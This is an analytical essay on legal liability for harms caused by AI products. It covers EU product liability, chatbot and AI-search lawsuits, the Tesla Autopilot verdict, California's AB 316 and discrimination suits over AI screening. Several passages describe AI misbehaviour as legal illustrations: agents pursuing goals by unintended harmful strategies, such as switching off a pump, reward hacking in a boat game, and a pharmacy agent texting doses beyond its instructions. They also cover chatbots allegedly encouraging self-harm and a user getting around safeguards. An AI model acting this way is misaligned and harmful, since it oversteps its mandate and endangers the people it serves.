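A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose a family buys an AI agent to reduce its electricity bill. One rainy night, the agent switches off the pump that keeps the basement dry, and the water ruins the furniture. Switching off the pump is an unintended strategy for lowering the bill. The family has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. It does not have to prove that the company was careless or that a better design was available, as many American courts would require.

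If the claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and test results. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company may also have to compile new documents or present technical records in an understandable form. The Inclusive Communities Project, by contrast, lost its second American case before reaching the disclosure stage.

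The court must presume that the agent was defective if any of the following is true:

- The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a breach of the AI Act's safety requirements could create a presumption that the product is defective. This will have little effect until the Act's high-risk duties begin to apply.

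Once the family proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the family only has to show that the agent was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the flood, and does not have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, for instance by using the logs to show that a family member switched off the pump.

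The main uncertainty is what people are entitled to expect from a new kind of product. A court would probably find that an agent for saving electricity should not flood the house. It is harder to say how safe a general-purpose agent should be when its owner gives it a vague goal and access to everything. Under the recitals, a company cannot escape liability just by warning of every conceivable side effect.

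### Learning and undiscoverable defects

Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A recital in the European Union's product liability law adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behavior causes harm. This comes close to answering Matthias's responsibility gap directly, because it treats the decision to build such a product as a reason for liability. However, the recital guides courts without binding them, and a claim still requires the product to be defective.

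Manufacturers are normally not liable if the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose that defense when the defect comes from software, or the lack of a safety update, within their control. So a company that can still update its agent cannot avoid liability by proving that the agent learned to switch off pumps only after the family bought it.

The company's best remaining argument may be the "development risk" defense, which applies if the company proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company's own ignorance is no defense. For a product that stays under the manufacturer's control, the relevant period seems to continue until that control ends. If so, a developer would have to consider research published after the release.

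As with foreseeability in negligence, much depends on how the court describes the defect. The company would say that no known test could have revealed that this agent would switch off this pump. The family would reply that the defect was a tendency to pursue a goal with no regard for anything else, which researchers had described for years. The family's description seems better, because the agent would have been just as unsafe if it had switched off a freezer full of food instead. But the company's argument is stronger when the behavior is more novel.

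### The losses it leaves out

Only individuals can claim compensation under the European Union's Directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for work. It also covers lost or corrupted data, unless the owner used the data for work. According to the recitals, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

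Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe would qualify for compensation under the product liability law. PocketOS would get nothing for its deleted database, because it is a company and the data was professional, and the car rental firms that relied on the database would get nothing either. The two customers whose accounts were emptied in Singapore could not claim, because their losses were purely financial. Scott Shambaugh could claim only if the attack had caused a recognized psychological injury, since the law does not cover damage to reputation. A woman with an unfairly low credit limit would have to use the EU's separate discrimination laws, which cover unjustified discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination.

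Victims can still bring these other claims under national law, but without the Directive's rules on disclosure and proof. So the Directive works best for an AI product that injures a consumer or damages a home, but agents that work online are more likely to cause financial loss, damage reputations or harm businesses.

### Late national laws and the objections from both sides

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries were behind schedule in the summer of 2026. With less than four months left before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting their laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. In a country that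 misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

National laws will also differ on some points. Finland does not allow the development risk defense, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The family with the flooded basement might therefore win its case in Finland but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden also plan to make the presumptions for complex cases easier to obtain, which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

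Products already on the market before December 9, 2026 stay under the 1985 law. Under the recitals, a substantial modification counts as a new release, whether it comes from an update or the system's own learning. An agent that went on sale in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

Businesses mainly object that the rules are burdensome. The law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims because the Directive covers more products and losses, and the EU acknowledged in the Omnibus that complying with the AI Act was more burdensome than expected. The objection is stronger against the AI Act, which imposes costs on careful and careless companies alike before anything has gone wrong. The Directive makes a company pay damages only after a defective product has harmed someone, although careful companies will still have to pay for insurance and keep more records.

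When the Commission announced that it would drop the AI Liability Directive, civil society groups called for a robust liability framework in an open letter, according to Verfassungsblog. Frattone argues that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, because victims would have gained most from easier access to evidence. Reviving the proposal would help people with financial or reputational losses only if they could show that someone was at fault. To cover harm that occurs despite reasonable care, the EU would have to extend strict liability to more kinds of loss, which would also expose AI companies to the largest claims.

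## Lawsuits over chatbots, search summaries and driver assistance, 2024 to 2026

While the European Union was rewriting its laws, people in North America and Germany were suing companies whose AI products had misled, defamed or injured someone. The companies blamed the machine, the user, or the user's failure to check or heed a warning. Courts have mostly rejected these defenses so far, though on several legal grounds.

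The outcomes also differ in how much they decide. A final judgment ends a dispute, but it normally binds other courts only if it comes from a higher court in the same system. An American judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit at the start assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. A settlement creates no precedent. The decisions below come from trial courts and a small-claims tribunal, and the best-known American chatbot case ended in a settlement.

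### A chatbot's promise of a refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already traveled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, which allowed no reductions after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights in both directions and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

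Air Canada raised three defenses, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its site. It also relied on its contract terms, but that defense failed because it never produced them as evidence.

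Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline's first defense in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The words "separate legal entity" are Rivers's paraphrase, but later accounts often attribute them to the airline, as *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) does. On the second defense, Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

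Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, an exception to the courts' usual reluctance to compensate purely financial loss. The claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them false or misleading information, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it. The company owed Moffatt this duty because he was its customer. A stranger like Scott Shambaugh could not bring this claim, because he was not the agent's customer and did not rely on anything it told him.

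Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but his decision contains nothing about how the airline built or tested the chatbot. Air Canada had offered no evidence about this, or even about what kind of software the chatbot was. He seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's silence. An airline with good testing records would have had a stronger defense, so the case doesn't establish that a company must pay for every mistake its chatbot makes.

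Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court. Its decisions do not bind judges in Canada or elsewhere. The case is influential mainly because the airline's argument was so easy to reject.

### Google's search summaries

Google's "AI Overviews" answer the user's question in a short text above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, someone searched for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It accused the company of luring customers into subscriptions and billing them after telephone calls that never took place. The AI had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with other companies. The first source it cited was a law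 firm's warning that mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

The publishers complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the publishers to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, a similar text had appeared again.

Google argued in court that it only displayed other people's information and so, like any search engine, was liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. It also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. On May 28, 2026, a Munich regional court rejected both arguments and ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because the AI had written it in its own words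 and order and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages (LG München I, 2026). The court also reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

Germany's highest civil court had treated search engines leniently because the internet would be unusable without them and they cannot investigate every page they list. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to overviews. People can search without overviews, and Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on. The judges also worried about leaving victims without a remedy, since the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusation.

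In response to the argument that people can check the links, the court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if a careful reader could learn the truth from the article inside. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. This seems right, since Google offers the feature to save people from reading the pages.

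German law let the court order Google to stop without finding anyone at fault. The ruling is therefore stricter than a negligence standard, but it applies only to future conduct. The publishers asked for an injunction, not damages. To claim damages for lost sales under the same part of the German Civil Code, they would ordinarily have to prove intent or negligence. The court also suggested that a duty to check an overview might arise only after someone complains, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice.

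Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a perfume case. A company in a cosmetics group objected that Google's AI named cheap imitations when users asked for alternatives to the company's brands. Trademark law applies only to someone who actively uses a brand name in their own commercial communication. The court found that Google did not control what the AI wrote and only provided the technical means to present what others had written (LG Berlin II, 2026). Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) considers this approach closer to how AI search works in practice and to Europe's traditional distinction between publishers and intermediaries.

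The two rulings are legally compatible, because one concerned false accusations and the other the use of a brand name. But the courts disagreed about whether a company controls what its model writes, a factual question that matters in many AI cases. The Berlin court is right that nobody at Google chose the words. The Munich court's view fits the publishers' problem better, because only Google could correct the text.

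In September 2026, a court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling. Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation, had generated answers saying that a doctor had a criminal conviction and had been suspended from his post, an error that mixed him up with another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the day he found out, and Google declined to act. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the court said Google could have discovered the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. The court prohibited three versions of the text less than four weeks after he first complained.

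An order like this is harder to obey than one to delete a web page because, as the Berlin judgment describes, the AI writes a new text for every search. The same accusation could reappear in different words, so Google would have to prevent the model from repeating it.

The Munich and Aachen orders are both preliminary. Courts issue them quickly, on evidence such as sworn statements, and a full trial can reach a different result. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google planned to appeal. The company told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information that already exists on the web. That is a weak answer in this case, because the accusation existed only in the overview.

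Schneier, a security expert, supports the Munich ruling. He argues that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their errors, and that a lighter rule for AI would reward companies for replacing those people with it. Citing tests that found mistakes in about 10 percent of Google's AI summaries, he estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong ones every second. That estimate is too high, because it assumes that every search produces a summary. He acknowledges that most errors do no harm, but there are so many that the rest could still hurt many people. One of them may be the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

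### Tesla and the distracted driver

Unlike Google's users, who had done nothing wrong, the driver in a Florida case against Tesla had plainly been careless, and a jury had to decide how much of the blame was his.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to stay alert. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

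Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and he was not watching the road. Blaming the driver had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But the driver's side brought that suit, while Benavides and Angulo had never used Autopilot or accepted any warning about it.

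Judge Beth Bloom let the jury consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla's warnings were adequate. She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with them. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal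 Autopilot Crash*.

Nobody accused Tesla of intending the crash, but Florida allows punitive damages for gross negligence as well as intentional misconduct. The state defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company can therefore face a very large penalty for harm it did not intend if it knew of the danger and did too little about it.

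Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict. It argued that the jury had blamed it for a distracted driver's conduct, and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jurors, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

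The case then moved to a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, the three states the court covers, asked it to void the award or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng Technology (2026). Tesla also claims that a pretrial agreement set the same limit. If the limit is based on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it is based on the victims' whole loss, the limit would be about $387 million and the punitive damages would not change.

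A jury gives no reasons, and its verdict binds only the parties. An appeals ruling would carry much more weight with trial judges in those three states. For now, the case shows that a user's serious carelessness does not necessarily excuse a company whose design made it more dangerous. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, Uber settled before a jury could divide the blame between it and the safety driver.

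Dividing fault this way may help developers of AI agents less than it helps carmakers. McGee bore two-thirds of the blame because he was supposed to be watching the road. Companies market agents as not needing constant supervision, so a jury may find the user less careless and assign more of the fault to the developer.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Autopilot was part of a car, which is obviously a product, but families who sue over chatbots first have to establish that product liability applies to software that produces conversation.

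Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Orlando in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14, after months of conversations on the company's app, Character.AI, where users talk with chatbots that play fictional characters. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the company had released the app to children without adequate safeguards. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders.

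Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the chatbots' words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, and that the app was a service, not a product. Google argued that it had not made the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including those for negligence and product liability. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable for supplying a component. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' free speech rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a language model's output is speech. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

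After the order, Garcia still had to prove that the app was defective and that it had caused Sewell's death, and Character Technologies could have raised its free speech defense again with more evidence. But in January 2026, the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and several others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms they did not disclose. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Before the settlement, Character Technologies had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

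Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. According to the complaint, ChatGPT discouraged him from talking to his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged hundreds of his messages but nobody intervened, and that the company designed the model to encourage emotional dependence and rushed its safety testing. They seek damages for product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

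The Raines later amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct, because OpenAI had relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm before Adam died. The parents would have to show that OpenAI knew the danger when it chose to relax the rules. They would not need to show that the company wanted anyone to die.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the complaint in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts before he began using it, and that he had got around its safeguards. It also pointed to its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. No judge or jury had decided which account was right by the end of 2025, so the complaint and the answer show how each side frames the law but not how a court will apply it.

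### What changes when a chatbot is a product

If a chatbot is a product and not just a service, the family can focus on its design rather than on whether the company was careless. The family might show that a reasonable age check or an automatic end to dangerous conversations would have made the app safer. In states that ask whether a design meets ordinary consumers' expectations, the family may not need to identify a better one. Product liability also extends to suppliers of defective components, which is why it mattered to Google. Some bills in Congress would classify AI systems as products.

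American courts have long refused to apply product liability to ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled against two people who became severely ill because they had relied on a guide to wild mushrooms, holding that product liability covered the physical book but not the information in it. In the order, Conway tried to follow that distinction by separating the app's features from what the characters wrote. Age checks are easy to classify as features, but a model's tendency to agree with a desperate user is much harder to classify because it comes from training yet appears only in what the model writes.

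The free speech defense also fits awkwardly with claims that nobody intended the output, because the more a company insists that no person chose a chatbot's words, the harder it is to present them as its own expression. Character Technologies therefore relied on its users' right to hear them, an interest that Ayres and Balkin consider no stronger than a speaker's. Google, by contrast, denied in Munich that the overview was its own statement. Courts may eventually have to decide whether AI output can be a company's speech when the company wants free speech protection but not when someone sues it for defamation.

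Causation may be the hardest issue for the families. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the link between a defendant's wrong and the death. Many now make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or when it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct. A company can still argue that the person was already in danger and that other causes mattered more. Long conversation records make it easier to see how a chatbot responded, but they cannot show what would have happened without it.

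A manufacturer can generally use misuse as a defense only if the misuse was not reasonably foreseeable, as when someone uses a lawn mower to trim a hedge. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm weakens this defense because it suggests that the company foresaw such use. The company also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Adam's conduct could still reduce the damages if a jury assigned him part of the fault, as the Florida jury did with McGee, although jurors may hesitate to blame a child in distress.

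No developer in the chatbot cases wanted its product to encourage self-harm, but each knew that vulnerable people would talk to it. That knowledge makes it easier to prove that the harm was foreseeable than it would be if an agent had found a new way to do damage.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. They can still raise other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

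The legislators had in mind AI systems that adopt strategies their developers didn't intend. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's May 2025 analysis, *AB 316* (2025), gives the example of an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its developers rewarded it for points, expecting it to win races, but it learned to score more by driving in circles, crashing into other boats and catching fire. The analysis also cites Air Canada's defense of its chatbot as the kind of argument the bill would prevent.

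Two industry groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill as premature and likely to discourage innovation. TechNet added that the bill risked making companies strictly liable for any harm associated with AI. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability. In its view, the bill only removed a theoretical defense that no one seemed to have used in California and that would probably have failed.

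The committee was right about strict liability. Suppose, for example, that a pharmacy tells an AI agent to reduce phone calls to its staff. The agent starts texting answers to customers' questions about doses, though nobody told it to, and a customer takes too much of a drug and becomes ill. If she sues for negligence, the pharmacy cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. But she still has to prove that the pharmacy was careless, perhaps because it let the agent send messages that no pharmacist had read.

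The pharmacy can reply that it tested the agent thoroughly and could not have foreseen the messages. It can also argue that something else made her ill, that she ignored the label on the bottle, or that the agent's developer should bear part of the loss. If the jury accepts that the pharmacy took reasonable care, she recovers nothing from it, though she still could under strict liability.

The California law probably matters most when a company argues that the AI was a separate actor that broke the chain of causation, as a human wrongdoer sometimes can. For example, if a driver leaves a car unlocked and a thief runs someone over with it, a court may hold only the thief responsible. Under the California law, a company cannot use an AI agent's independence as a defense in the same way.

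The outcome is less clear when the agent's independence is the reason the harm was hard to foresee. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee wrote that autonomy might lead defendants to argue that an AI acted unforeseeably, and that the bill sought to prevent this. But the enacted law still allows evidence about foreseeability. The pharmacy could therefore present the test results it would have used to show that the agent acted on its own, as long as it argued that no reasonable pharmacy would have expected the messages. A judge would have to decide whether this is a permitted argument about foreseeability or a rewording of the forbidden defense.

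## Suits over hiring and lending software, and the federal retreat from disparate impact, 2023 to 2026

California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming the AI, but a company that sells hiring or screening software is more likely to blame its customers, because they make the final decision. Judges in California and Massachusetts have refused to dismiss discrimination suits on that ground. The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact, the doctrine that makes unintended discrimination unlawful.

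### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man in his 40s with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting software and got none of them. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He does not allege that Workday was his employer or would have become one, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

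Federal employment discrimination laws mostly bind employers, which was the main obstacle to Mobley's suit against Workday. But the laws define an employer to include its agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent of the companies that use its software. She reasoned that when an employer lets someone else reject applicants, it delegates a traditional hiring function, and whoever performs that function must obey the same law. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some applicants and rejected others, which Lin considered part of the hiring decision. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which only sorts applicants by criteria the employer has chosen.

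Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because the complaint gave too little reason to think that Workday meant to disadvantage anyone. That left mainly claims about the software's effects.

The agent in this reasoning is Workday, not its software, so agency law can apply to a vendor that takes over part of its customer's job even though it does not apply to the AI itself.

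According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), Lin wanted to avoid loopholes in liability, and the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's agency theory. An employer is already responsible for a test it buys, as Duke Power was, which limits the loophole. But without a claim against the vendor, someone whom the same software rejected for 100 jobs might have to sue 100 employers.

It is unclear how far the ruling extends. If a manager pastes 200 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten, the chatbot does more than a spreadsheet because it judges the applicants, but its developer never agreed to screen anyone for that employer. A company that sells an AI agent for recruiting is much closer to Workday's position. It would make little difference if the agent devised its own ranking method, because Lin's reasoning depends on the function the employer delegated,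 not the method used.

### Thousands of applicants, one policy

On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over can choose to join. By then four other plaintiffs had joined Mobley, and they too had applied for hundreds of jobs, according to the order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Lin did not consider the size of the group a reason to leave its members uninformed about the case.

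The plaintiffs had to identify a single policy that affected them all. Lin accepted that relying on Workday's AI to recommend candidates counted as one, whether the software ranked people or filtered them out. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is low. Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, objects that she gave more weight to the plaintiffs' description of the products than to Workday's evidence.

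Workday then argued that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. The relevant clause covers practices that adversely affect a person's "status as an employee", which an applicant does not yet have. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have read the law that way, according to HR Dive, so an age claim like this one would probably fail in Chicago or Atlanta. The claim survived Lin's order of March 6, 2026, but an appeals court could still agree with Workday. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order had changed little.

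In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Workday had argued that the law did not cover its screening of people outside California for jobs elsewhere. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that she looked to what Workday had done at its California headquarters. If that reasoning holds, a software company's home state could matter more than where the rejected applicants live.

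By September, the plaintiffs were asking to represent a wider class of applicants, including Black applicants, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. The dispute concerns three features:

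- Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting.
- Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening.
- Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to consider.

Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that a court would have to decide job by job whether it acted as an employer's agent. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000 people.

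Workday also compares the employers the plaintiffs applied to. Of these, 112 had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 had not, and the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from both groups. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most applications fail with or without AI. A useful comparison would show whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones where the features were on.

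Nobody seems to have made that comparison. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include ages, and their expert did not analyze age or give an opinion on causation. If so, their case has a serious gap, because a disparate impact claim starts with proof that a particular practice caused a difference between groups. An analyst could estimate ages from graduation dates, with some errors, much as auditors estimate gender from names.

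Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated or whether Workday was in fact anyone's agent. If she breaks up the collective, each applicant could still sue alone, but few could afford the experts.

### Settlements over tenant screening and student loans

SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, used a defense similar to Workday's. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a federal housing voucher, sued in 2022 after a landlord turned her down because of her score. The suit alleged that the score counted debts unrelated to rent but ignored vouchers, and that this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants in particular. If a voucher pays $1,200 of a $1,600 rent, the tenant owes only $400 a month, so an old credit card debt is a poorer guide to whether the landlord will get paid.

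SafeRent replied that landlords decided whom to accept. In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the housing discrimination claims against the company proceed anyway. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, including lawyers' fees, without admitting wrongdoing, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. The settlement also bars SafeRent for five years from scoring applicants who use vouchers unless an independent organization has validated the score.

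In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. One model considered the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. It denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models for unfair effects, keep written policies on its use of AI, and report to the attorney general.

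Neither settlement sets a precedent, and no court decided whether the scores were unlawful. But the settlements' terms address the problem Barocas and Selbst describe, in which a company never looks for a pattern it did not intend.

### Executive Order 14281

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026).

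A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognized it in housing law in 2015, so in those areas the order mainly affects which cases the government brings. In September 2025 the EEOC, which had backed Mobley a year earlier, moved to close its pending disparate impact investigations. Workers can still sue, but they lose the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit.

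Credit law was easier to change because the effects test was in Regulation B. The CFPB proposed removing the test in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the proposal unchanged on April 22, 2026, and the new rule took effect on July 21.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaces the sentence about an effects test with one stating that the Act does not provide for such a test. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if it is a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of that trait.

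Intent is harder to prove in discrimination law than in tort law, where knowing that a result is practically certain is enough. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means choosing a policy at least partly because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A lender could therefore learn that its model gives women lower credit limits, keep the model because it is profitable, and still not intend to discriminate under this test.

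### The argument over the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The CFPB argues mainly from the words of the statute:

1. In the Texas housing case, the Supreme Court looked for words about the consequences of actions. Housing law has them ("otherwise make unavailable"), and so does employment law ("otherwise adversely affect").
2. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids creditors to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of sex, race and other traits.
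3. The Act therefore covers only intentional discrimination, and committee reports cannot add what the text leaves out.

The age discrimination law supports this argument. One of its clauses simply forbids discrimination, and another refers to adverse effects. In 2005 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims only under the second. Supporters of the rule add that the committee reports date from 1976, two years after Congress wrote the key words of the credit law.

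Critics have a good answer in the Texas housing case itself. The Fair Housing Act's separate section on home loans and similar transactions makes it illegal to "discriminate against any person" because of race or another trait. That section has no phrase about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held that it allows disparate impact claims. If those words cover a mortgage model with unintended effects, it is hard to see why nearly identical words would not cover a credit card model.

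The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this part of its decision. It also points to an exemption in the same section for appraisers who consider factors other than race and other protected traits. Such an exemption would be pointless unless neutral factors could otherwise lead to liability, and the credit law has no similar exemption. The reply has some force because Justice Kennedy relied on the exemption. But he also wrote that the Court had previously read similar wording to cover effects, which favors the critics.

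The critics' argument about punitive damages is less convincing. The credit law tells courts setting these damages to consider how far a violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are not. The CFPB answers that the words may refer to different degrees of intent. A simpler answer is that a lender can accidentally break the law's paperwork duties, such as sending rejected applicants a notice.

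Earlier court decisions lean toward the critics but do not settle the question. In 1982, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that a widow did not have to prove intent when she sued American Express for canceling her supplementary card after her husband died. The CFPB counts one other appeals court that accepted disparate impact claims under the credit law, though the Supreme Court later vacated that decision on other grounds. It counts two more that assumed such claims were possible without deciding. It says none of these courts analyzed the law's text closely.

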